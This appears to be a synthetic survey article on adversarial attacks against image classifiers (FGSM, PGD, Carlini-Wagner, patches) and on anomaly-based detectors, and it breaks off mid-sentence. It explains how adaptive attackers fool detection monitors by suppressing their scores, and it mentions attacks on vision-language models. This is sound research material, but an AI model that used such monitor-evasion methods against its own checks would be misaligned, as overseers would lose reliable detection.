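# Adversarial Examples in Image Classifiers and Whether Anomaly Detection Can Catch Them Without a Rule

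## Adversarial images and what it means to detect them without a rule

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-studied cases are photographs. A person still sees a cat in the altered picture, while an image classifier (a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes) labels it a dog. The attacker changes only the input, at the time of use, and not the model or its training data. Newer models are still vulnerable. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) cites an attack with a success rate near 100 percent against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading commercial models of 2025.

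Some defences try to make the classifier itself harder to fool, while others leave it unchanged and add a monitor that rejects suspicious inputs. A monitor based on descriptions of known attacks, like a virus scanner based on a list of known viruses, may miss new ones. This is the appeal of a monitor based only on how the classifier behaves on ordinary images, which flags any departure from that behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether this can work against an attacker who is trying to evade it, partly because they use a few terms loosely.

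### From pixels to a label

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers.

A neural network passes this list through a series of layers. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, write the work of layer i as

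Fᵢ(x) = ReLU(Aᵢ · Fᵢ₋₁(x) + bᵢ)

where x is the image, Aᵢ is a table of weights and bᵢ a list of offsets, both learned in training, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The numbers that come out of the layers are the activations. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. The label is the class with the highest probability.

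Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, and a classifier gives a picture the logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the label is cat. An attack can change the label without moving the logits far. If it changes them to 1.4, 1.6 and 0, the probabilities become 0.41, 0.49 and 0.10, and the label becomes dog.

The model's behaviour means everything measurable while it processes an image, including its activations, its outputs, how the outputs shift when someone slightly disturbs the input, and even the power the chip draws. A monitor can watch any of these.

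### How small a change counts

Write x for the original image, x′ for the altered one and C for the classifier's label. In the review by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, the attacker looks for an x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ < ε and C(x′) ≠ C(x).

The number ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses which wrong label the classifier should output. The true label must stay the same, though the formula doesn't state this. If someone repaints a cat as a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct. Keeping ε small only approximates this condition, because no formula can specify what a person would see.

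The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change. The two most common are L-infinity, the largest change to any single pixel value, and L2, the Euclidean length of the whole change. If an attacker changes the pixels of a four-pixel grey image by +3, −4, 0 and 0, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the L-infinity size is 4 and the L2 size is √(9 + 16) = 5. If the attacker instead changes all four by 4, the L-infinity size is still 4, but the L2 size rises to 8.

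A common L-infinity budget is 8/255, which Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) use for most of their attacks in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*. It lets every colour value change by up to 8 of the 255 steps, about 3 percent of the range. Using the full budget on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture gives an L2 size of about 1.74, on a scale where black and white are one unit apart. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1.74 could instead change one value from black to white and still have budget left, so L-infinity and L2 limits allow quite different pictures.

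Some attacks have no fixed budget and search for the smallest change that works. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average L2 change of 2.05 against an unprotected classifier. Spread evenly over the image's 784 pixels, that is about 7% of each pixel's range.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector gives each input a score s(x) and rejects the input when the score exceeds a threshold τ. It can set τ using clean images alone. SAEgis, the detector in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs*, scores a held-out set of clean images and sets τ at the value that only 2 percent of them exceed. Any detector can set its threshold this way, however its score was built.

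Two rates describe how well a detector does at a given threshold. Suppose it sees 100 attacked images and 1,000 normal ones:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked images | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Normal images | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of attacks flagged, here 90 out of 100, or 90 percent. The false positive rate is the share of normal images flagged, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5 percent. A stricter threshold flags more attacks but also more normal images. How much a 5 percent false positive rate matters in practice depends on how rare attacks are.

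Papers often report a single number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a random attacked image scores as more suspicious than a random normal one. For example, if three normal images score 1, 2 and 4 and two attacked images score 3 and 5, the attacked image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

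The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use, so it can make a detector look better than it is in practice. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) tested an earlier detector, ODIN, on photographs of scenes unlike the classifier's training data. ODIN's AUROC was 0.856, but with the threshold set to reject 5 percent of normal images, it caught only 45.6 percent of the unfamiliar ones.

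Papers also differ in what they count. Some detectors judge a batch of images at once, and *USAD* (2026) reports a false alarm rate of about 5 percent, which is the share of clean batches flagged.

### Written rules, learned rules and anomaly detectors

Detectors differ most in where the score comes from. Some use a rule written by a person, who decides in advance what attacks look like and how to measure it. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) uses a fixed formula that measures how sharply neighbouring pixel values change, on the idea that adversarial noise adds to such changes. The detector needs no training on attacks and no access to the classifier.

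A detector can learn its rule from examples, so nobody has to specify what an attack looks like. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) measure how an image's activations at each layer are positioned among those of its nearest normal neighbours. They then train a simple classifier on these measurements to separate attacked images from normal and randomly noised ones.

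A rule learned from example attacks may fit only those attacks. Lee and colleagues trained one such detector, which combined an estimate of how crowded an image's neighbourhood is with the classifier's own confidence, and tested it on a many-step attack called BIM. It reached an AUROC of 0.968 when trained on BIM but only 0.031 when trained on FGSM, the one-step version of the same attack. The second score is far worse than guessing, because the detector nearly always ranked attacked images as more normal than the normal ones. Lee and colleagues' own detector fell only from 0.998 to 0.995 under the same change, so learned rules can fail this way but do not always.

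An anomaly detector is trained only on normal inputs. *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (2021), for example, trains a network to reconstruct maps of which pixels mattered to the classifier's decision on normal images, and treats poor reconstruction as a sign of an adversarial image. In *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection*, Cheng, Hussein and colleagues (2022) propose anomaly detection so that defenders don't have to retrain for each new attack. They report AUROCs of 0.949 on CIFAR-10 and 0.897 on the harder CIFAR-100, with performance on most attacks comparable to that of detectors trained on adversarial examples.

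The idea of detecting attacks without a rule for each one is older than the image classifiers it is now applied to. In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, which described a way to detect break-ins to computer systems. Denning reasoned that anyone exploiting a system's weaknesses would have to use the system abnormally. A monitor could therefore build statistical profiles of ordinary activity from audit records and raise an alarm when activity departed from them, without knowing which weakness the intruder had found. Later work in computer security distinguished this approach, anomaly detection, from misuse detection, which matches activity to the patterns of known attacks. Anomaly detection still rests on the assumption that attacks will show up in whatever the designer has chosen to measure.

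Surveys of adversarial images usually divide detectors into "supervised" ones, which train on attacks, and "unsupervised" ones, which train on normal data. *MEAD* (2022) classifies the method of Ma and colleagues as supervised. It classifies feature squeezing as unsupervised; this method compares the classifier's outputs before and after simplifying the image. The division is sound, but papers do not always follow it, and a detector described as "attack-agnostic" or tested on "unknown attacks" may have used attack examples at some stage.

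The detector of Lee and colleagues summarises the activations of normal training images as one bell-shaped cloud per class and scores a new image by its distance from the nearest cloud. This step is anomaly detection, but the detector then adds up distances from several layers, using weights learned by a classifier trained on attacked images. In the "unknown attack" test, those images came from FGSM. Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021), in *Unity is strength*, likewise fitted both settings and weights on FGSM before testing on "unknown" attacks. Such tests are useful for showing whether a rule learned from one attack carries over to others, but the detectors still rely on a learned rule. Krakover and colleagues, who rebuilt Lee's detector for comparison, ran one version tuned to each attack and another that assumed no knowledge of the attack type.

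SAEgis is harder to label. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, without using any attacks. It also sets its detection threshold from clean images. But it uses only 256 of the 32,768 features for detection, and it selects them by comparing attacked images with clean ones. SAEgis also tested a plain anomaly score, the autoencoder's error in reconstructing its input, but this differed negligibly between clean and attacked images, so the method needed the attack examples to tell them apart.

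Even the detector of Krakover and colleagues, which fits its score on just 200 clean images, is not entirely free of rules. It uses CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in a common space, to measure how close an image lies to ten captions that describe attacks in plain English, such as "An image with high-frequency noise". The researchers also compared captions by how well they separated clean from attacked images, and left a poor one off the final list. This relies on knowledge of attacks much less than training on them does, and some reliance is hard to avoid because researchers test their detectors on known attacks before publishing. The best way to check whether a detector works without a rule is to ask what determined its score, its threshold and the choices in between.

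### What the attacker knows

A detection rate means little unless we know what the attacker knew about both the classifier and the detector. For the classifier, the US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the system, from black-box attackers, who can at most send queries and read the answers, with a range of gray-box cases in between. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), a draft of the next edition that has been open for comment since November 2026, keeps attacker knowledge as one of its basic categories.

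An attacker's knowledge of the detector is separate from their knowledge of the classifier, and Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of it. An unaware attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. A partly informed attacker knows the detector's design and how it was trained, but does not have its parameters. A fully informed attacker also has the parameters. An attacker can therefore have white-box access to the classifier and still be unaware of the detector, and many published detection rates were measured against attackers of this kind.

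Carlini and Wagner imitate the partly informed attacker by training a substitute on separate data, finding images that defeat it, and checking whether those images also defeat the original. They run this test only when a detector has caught the unaware attacker but failed against the fully informed one. Otherwise the test is unnecessary, because a detector that misses the unaware attacker has already failed, and one that stops the fully informed attacker should also stop anyone who knows less.

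An adaptive attack is one designed against a particular defence. To evade the written rule described above, the attacker would search for an image that fools the classifier while keeping the pixel statistic low. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* acknowledges that this can bring the statistic close to its value for clean images, but with a lower success rate or a larger budget. The size of this trade-off differs between detectors and has to be measured by experiment.

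### Three positions

Some researchers hold that attacks leave a statistical trace, because an image that looks like a cat but is classified as a dog must take an unusual route through the network. In *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022) suggest that this route runs through connections that training barely changed and that normal images hardly use.

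Others hold that an attacker who knows how the detector works can remove any trace it measures by searching for an altered image that fools the classifier and also keeps the detector's score low. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detectors this way and concluded that the properties thought to distinguish adversarial examples are not intrinsic to them.

Another view is that detection works when the attacker has limited access. An attacker who cannot inspect the detector, or who can learn about the system only by sending it queries, may not find out what to hide from it. NIST describes black-box attacks like these as the most practical kind.

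## How attacks on image classifiers developed

### Spam filters and malware detectors

People were deliberately evading machine-learning systems before deep learning. At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed that one spam filter could learn which words to add to a spam email to get it past another. In the same year, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that linear spam filters in general had this weakness. A linear filter gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in an email. A spammer can therefore keep the sales pitch and add enough "good words" to bring the total below the spam threshold.

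In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (published in 2013, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues described an attack that works on both linear and non-linear classifiers. Many researchers had hoped that non-linear classifiers, including neural networks, would be harder to fool. Suppose a classifier computes a score g(x), which is positive for malicious inputs and negative for harmless ones. The attacker starts from a malicious input x⁰ and looks for the x with the lowest score within a distance d_max of x⁰. The attacker computes the gradient of g, which lists how fast the score changes as each feature increases, and uses it to move the input in short steps that lower the score. If a step goes beyond d_max, the attacker projects the input back to the edge of the allowed region.

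Following the gradient alone can lead to regions with no training data, where g may be flat or meaningless. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term that favours inputs close to known harmless ones. They called it the mimicry component, after attacks that disguise malicious network traffic as ordinary traffic to get past anomaly detectors. It was meant to help the search, and there was no separate detector to fool. But it gave one of the earliest gradient attacks a way to make an altered input look normal.

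They first tried the attack on MNIST digits, altering a "3" so that a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, would label it a "7". The attacker could change the image's grey levels by 5,000 in total, about 2.5 percent of the maximum possible change. The altered digit looked only faintly like a 7 without mimicry, but with mimicry it looked like a mixture of the two digits, so it may not meet the condition that the true label stays the same.

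The more realistic test was detecting malware in PDF files. The classifiers counted keywords in each file, and the attacker could only add keywords, because removing them tends to break the file. At a false positive rate of 0.5 percent, adding 5 to 10 keywords almost always got a malicious file past a linear SVM. Attackers who could not see inside the classifier did nearly as well by training a substitute on just 100 files, labelled by the real classifier, and designing their attacks against the substitute. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits these experiments as the first to show that non-linear malware detectors can also fail this way.

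Neural networks at first seemed much more robust than SVMs in these tests because their scores were almost flat far from the boundary, so the gradient gave the attacker no direction to follow. Once Biggio and colleagues added the mimicry term, the attack worked much better. They also suggested drawing the boundary tightly around the harmless samples as a defence, so that an attacker has to imitate them. This is close to anomaly detection, and they expected it to cause more false alarms.

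### Deep networks and transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in the deep networks that had recently become the best image classifiers. They looked for the smallest change r that gives an image x a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ such that f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1.

This is hard to solve directly, so they minimised a weighted sum instead,

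c·|r| + loss(x + r, l),

where the loss is small when the network gives label l a high probability. They searched over c to find a small change that still produced the wrong label, using a standard optimisation algorithm called L-BFGS.

The search succeeded on every image and network tested. In one demonstration, it altered a set of photographs so that AlexNet, then a well-known network, labelled all of them "ostrich". The average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than 2 of the 255 steps of a pixel value. Random noise is far less damaging. A network still correctly labelled 51 percent of MNIST digits under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, while changes less than a tenth as large, chosen by the search, reduced accuracy to zero.

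More surprisingly, adversarial examples transfer, meaning that one made against one network often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained three small networks. Networks A and B had different layer sizes but were trained on the same half, while C had the same layer sizes as A but was trained on the other half. They then tested all three on adversarial examples made against A.

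| Change to the test images | Size (root mean square) | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Same change, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes transferred poorly, especially to C. When enlarged by about 60 percent, they fooled B on nearly every image and C, which had seen none of A's training data, on 43 percent. An attacker who cannot inspect a classifier can therefore train a substitute, attack that, and make the change somewhat larger than needed to fool the substitute. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes transfer between more dissimilar models, from SVMs to neural networks and even between models with different tasks, such as outlining objects and detecting them.

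Szegedy and colleagues also asked how much a network could amplify a small change. For each layer, they computed an upper bound on how much the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. In AlexNet, the bounds for the eight main layers range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. A small product would guarantee that no small change could alter the label, but one this large neither rules out such a change nor proves that one exists.

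Their tentative explanation was that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" that are extremely improbable under the natural distribution of images, yet so densely scattered that almost every image has one nearby. If so, a monitor that could measure how probable an image is might catch them. Whether anyone can build such a monitor is a separate question. The next explanation did not involve pockets.

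### Linearity and the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker adds a change η to the image x, the total becomes

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

If each input can change by at most ε, the best attack raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε. This increases the weighted sum by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and n is the number of inputs.

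A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If the average weight has size 0.01 and the attacker changes each input by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, in the direction that raises the weighted sum, the sum rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9. Adding 5.9 to one class's logit multiplies the odds of that class against any other by about 365. If the attacker instead moved each input up or down at random, most of the effects would cancel. With all weights of size 0.01, the sum would typically move by only about 0.015. This is why random noise does so little harm, and why an attacker can change the sum more in images with more pixels.

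A deep network isn't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that designers choose components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. Over a short distance, the gradient of the network's training loss J should then play the part of the weights. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, y for the correct label and ∇ₓJ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The attacker computes the gradient once, then raises or lowers each pixel by ε, whichever increases the loss. The attack takes one step, whereas L-BFGS needs a long search.

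On MNIST, with an ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, FGSM made a simple linear classifier misclassify 99.9 percent of the altered images. A deeper maxout network got 89.4 percent wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers. Changes of this size are visible, but people can still read the digits. The method could work with much smaller changes on photographs. An ε of 0.007 was enough to change a classifier's label for one ImageNet picture.

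Linearity may also explain transfer. If networks trained on the same task resemble the same linear classifier, a direction that fools one should fool the others. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues gave a linear classifier adversarial examples made against the maxout network. When both models were wrong, their labels matched 84.6 percent of the time. Combining networks didn't help much. A group of twelve still misclassified 87.9 percent of examples made against just one of its members.

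The evidence on linearity is mixed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation on networks made of exactly linear pieces. If it held exactly, an image and its FGSM version should lie on the same piece. They did not, and the networks were less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. But when Carlini and Wagner moved gradually from an image to its adversarial version, the logit of the target class rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. A network's output can be nearly linear along a path that crosses many pieces, so linearity seems a fair approximation of how these attacks work but an incomplete account of why networks are vulnerable to them. A later explanation is that networks rely on patterns that predict the label but that people do not notice.

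Goodfellow and colleagues also tested two models relevant to detection. The first, a radial basis function network, responds strongly only to inputs near points it has learned. FGSM fooled it on 55.4 percent of images, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2 percent, compared with 60.6 percent on clean images. Low confidence would have revealed many of the attacks, but they could not train deeper networks of this kind to work well. The second model was trained to represent the distribution of the images, on the theory that it could then distinguish real digits from fake ones. FGSM fooled it 97.5 percent of the time. Modeling normal images did not by itself protect a classifier, though this test did not measure whether the model could have flagged the attacks.

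### Defensive distillation and the search for the smallest change

Defences followed quickly, and the best known was defensive distillation. It changes the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, by dividing every logit by a constant called the temperature. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. A second network of the same size then learns to reproduce those probabilities, also at temperature 100. The defender sets the temperature back to 1 when the second network is put to use. The inventors reported that the method cut the success rate of attacks from 95 percent to 0.5 percent.

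Carlini and Wagner found in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) that the defence had blocked particular attack programs but left the network as vulnerable as before. Training at temperature 100 makes the logits about 100 times larger, so logits that would have been 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck become 200, 100 and 0. At temperature 1, the probability of "dog" is then about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and that of "truck" is too small for a standard 32-bit number to hold. The computed gradient is usually zero too, so the attacker has no direction to follow, much as with the flat scores of Biggio and colleagues' neural networks. Carlini and Wagner got an existing attack to work again by reducing the size of the logits and making two other small changes. It then produced the chosen wrong label on 96.4 percent of MNIST images, changing 4.7 percent of the pixels on average.

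A month later they published an attack that became a standard test for defences. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, minimise

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),

where δ is the change to the image. The first part keeps the change small. The second part gives the wrong label t, and works on the logits Z:

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

With κ = 0, f is how far the target's logit is below the highest of the others, or zero if it isn't below. Suppose the target is "dog" and the logits for cat, dog and truck are 2, 1 and 0. Then f is 2 − 1 = 1. If the attack changes the logits to 1.4, 1.6 and 0, dog has the highest logit and f is 0, so the attack then works only on shrinking the change to the image. With κ = 5, the search continues until dog's logit leads by 5, which gives a more confident mistake that is more likely to transfer.

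The constant c balances the two parts, and the attack finds a good value by trying about 20 values. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f and found that the worst needed about three times as much change to the image as the best. Versions based on probabilities did badly because a confident network's probabilities hardly move at first, while its logits change at a much steadier rate. For one probability-based version, the gradient averaged about one millionth at the original image but one half at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c suited the whole search.

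On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the attack always succeeded, with an average L2 change of 0.33 for a randomly chosen wrong label. For the easiest wrong label, the average was 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool, the best earlier method. On ImageNet, the L-infinity version caused errors with an average change of 0.004, about one step on the 255-step pixel scale. FGSM could also cause an arbitrary error with a change that small, but it produced a randomly chosen label only 2 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the new attack.

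The attack also succeeded every time against defensive distillation. The average L2 change rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The defence therefore made attacks slightly harder but did not reduce their success rate to 0.5 percent. Carlini and Wagner also showed that confident adversarial examples made against an undefended network transferred to the distilled one, so an attacker did not need the distilled network's gradients. FGSM still failed after they corrected for the enlarged logits, and they could not explain why.

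### One change for many images, patches and printed objects

The attacks described so far compute a new change for each image and feed the altered file straight to the classifier. Other researchers dropped one or both of these conditions. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can compute in advance and add to many images. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) notes that such patterns can work against several models as well as on many images.

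A patch attack can be visible, but it changes only a limited area of the image. The security company McAfee stuck a two-inch strip of black tape on a speed limit sign, and a driver-assistance system formerly used by Tesla misread the sign and drove 50 miles per hour over the limit. The tape exceeds any small L-infinity budget because it greatly changes the pixels it covers.

A slight rotation or change in lighting can spoil an adversarial image designed for a computer file. Printed attacks have to work despite these changes because a camera captures them from different angles and in different light, and attackers can design for this. One group 3D-printed a toy turtle with a texture that made Google's object recognition system label it a rifle from any angle. Another altered the appearance of a stop sign so that a self-driving car's classifier classified it as a merge or speed limit sign.

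### The turn to detection

By 2016, researchers had proposed many defences meant to make classifiers label adversarial images correctly, but stronger attacks kept defeating them. Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2017 that no defence had yet succeeded, and that recent work had therefore turned to detecting and rejecting such images. In the same study, they defeated ten detectors from seven papers, all from the previous year.

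Detecting an attack seemed easier than resisting one because a detector only has to flag that something is wrong, while a defended classifier has to recognize an altered picture of a cat as a cat. Once an image is flagged, the system can refuse to answer or pass it to a person. This difference does not prove that detection is easier, and the failure of defensive distillation showed that a method could do well against existing attacks and badly against the next one.

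### Adversarial training

One way of making the classifier itself more robust did survive stronger attacks, at least in part. Adversarial training adds adversarial images to the training set with their correct labels. Szegedy and colleagues had tried it, but L-BFGS was too slow to produce examples in bulk. FGSM was cheap enough to make new ones continually as the network changed. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of the two kinds of loss:

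½ · J(θ, x, y) + ½ · J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y).

The maxout network's error on FGSM images fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent, and its accuracy on clean digits rose slightly. When an attack succeeded, the network's average confidence in the wrong label was still high, at 81.4 percent.

These figures came from testing against the same one-step attack used in training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that with larger budgets, a network trained on FGSM images learned to handle FGSM and nothing else. It had no resistance at all to an attack that took several steps. They proposed to train for the worst change within the budget, which they wrote as

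min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change δ in the allowed set S that makes the loss L as large as possible for a given network and image. In the outer part, the defender chooses parameters θ to make these worst losses small on average. If the worst loss for an image is small enough, no change in S can make the network mislabel that image.

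To approximate the inner maximum, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the FGSM step on a smaller scale:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

The symbol Π means projecting the result back into the budget. For L-infinity, this means clipping each pixel. Suppose a pixel starts at 100, the budget is 8 and each step α is 2. If brightening the pixel keeps raising the loss, it goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and stays there. Later steps can darken it again if changes elsewhere in the image reverse its gradient, whereas FGSM takes only one step. PGD usually starts at a random point within the budget. Biggio and colleagues' 2013 attack already combined gradient steps with projection, and PGD applies the same idea to deep networks.

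Training then alternates between the two problems. PGD alters each batch of images, and an ordinary training step adjusts the network to classify the altered batch correctly. Danskin's theorem justifies using the gradient at the inner maximum for the outer problem. Its conditions don't strictly hold for these networks, but the worst-case loss fell steadily in practice.

The scheme depends on PGD finding changes close to the worst possible. Mądry and colleagues checked this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. This suggests, but does not prove, that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated points with higher losses could exist.

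Network size also mattered, because small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class. On CIFAR-10, a large network trained this way with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 reached 87.3 percent accuracy on clean images, compared with 95.2 percent after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1 percent against FGSM and 45.8 percent against 20 steps of PGD. It was 64.2 percent against PGD examples transferred from a separately trained copy, so the attack was much less effective when the attacker did not know the exact parameters. On MNIST, the same approach kept 89.3 percent accuracy under the strongest attack tested, with a budget of 0.3, but accuracy fell sharply at slightly larger budgets.

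### Where robust accuracy stands

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can try every change, so published figures report accuracy under strong attacks, and a better attack can lower them. The public leaderboard RobustBench tests each entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also considers attacks designed for particular models. The best CIFAR-10 entry in March 2021 had a robust accuracy of 66.6 percent and an accuracy of 92.2 percent on unaltered images.

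Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 models on the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers, which have no protection against attacks. The most robust model in each category was as follows in July 2026:

| Images and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
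| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024, so higher scores than these may exist elsewhere. The CIFAR-10 figure is nearly 30 points above the 45.8 percent scored by Mądry and colleagues' network, even though that network was tested with a weaker set of attacks. Average scores are much lower than the best ones. The 98 CIFAR-10 entries with the L-infinity budget average 53.44 percent, and the 30 ImageNet entries, tested with a budget half as large, average 46.69 percent.

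The loss in clean accuracy comes partly from the choice of network, because the best ordinary classifiers often use different designs. When Bunzel compared each model only with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average loss on CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity budget fell from 12.0 to 7.6 points. On CIFAR-100 it was still 17.5 points.

Training also takes a lot of computation, since each PGD step needs another pass through the network. Faster methods risk catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses its resistance to many-step attacks during training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) describes a fast method that overfit this way in about half its runs. With an added safeguard, none of the four runs did, and a small network averaged 50.45 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. That is slightly better than other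 fast methods, but well below the leaderboard's best.

The gap between clean and robust accuracy is a rough measure of how much is left for a detector to catch. Of every 100 CIFAR-10 images, the leading L-infinity model gets about 6 wrong without any attack, and an attacker can make it fail on another 18. For the leading ImageNet model, the figures are about 21 and 17. An ordinary classifier has almost no robust accuracy at these budgets, so a detector paired with one would have to catch nearly every attack by itself.

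## The case for detection from a model's internal activations

### Why the route through the network should be unusual

An attacker can make a classifier label a cat photograph "dog" by changing each pixel by a few intensity levels. The altered photograph looks almost exactly like the original, so its activations in the first layers are still close to those of an ordinary cat photograph, but by the last layer they resemble those of a dog photograph. Real photographs of cats and dogs do not show this combination. A monitor that has learned what activations they typically produce at each layer should therefore detect the mismatch.

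The argument does not depend on how the attacker found the change. FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack all start with a small change to the pixels and end with a large change to the output. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2025), in *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data*, build a detector on this common feature. Writing a₁ for the output of the first layer and aₙ for that of the last, they conjecture that

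‖a₁(x′) − a₁(x)‖ < ‖aₙ(x′) − aₙ(x)‖,

where the bars stand for the L-infinity norm. They checked this with PGD attacks on ResNet-50, a widely used classifier of ImageNet photographs. Relative to the size of the activations, the attacks changed the layer just before the output more than they changed the first layer.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) make a geometric version of the argument in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. Photographs of real things are a tiny fraction of all possible grids of pixel values, and many researchers picture them as lying on a thin, curved surface, called a manifold, with a region for each class. Moving along the surface changes what the picture shows, for example from a cat to a dog. An adversarial change does not change what the picture shows, so Feinman and colleagues reason that it must push the image off the surface.

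The image might then land far from the region of real dogs, where a distance measure should catch it easily. But it might land close to that region, either near the boundary between the two classes or in a "pocket" of the kind Szegedy and colleagues proposed. Feinman and colleagues acknowledge that distance may not be enough in these cases.

The argument makes it likely that a difference exists somewhere in the network, but not that any particular measurement will find it. A network can have many thousands of activations, and every detector reduces them to a single score. Ordinary images can also produce unusual activations, since classifiers sometimes mistake a real cat for a dog without any attack. To some extent, these mistakes resemble attacks. In *When Not to Classify*, Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) found that a detector with a false positive rate of 8.5 percent on CIFAR-10 flagged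 15.9 percent of the unaltered images that the classifier misclassified.

### Measuring how well an image fits its assigned class

The simplest check is whether an image labelled "dog" has activations like those of other dogs. Feinman and colleagues use the last hidden layer, the one just before the logits, because deeper layers tend to arrange the classes more simply than the pixels do. They run the training images through the network and record this layer's activations, φ(x), for each one. When the classifier gives a new image the label t, they compute its kernel density,

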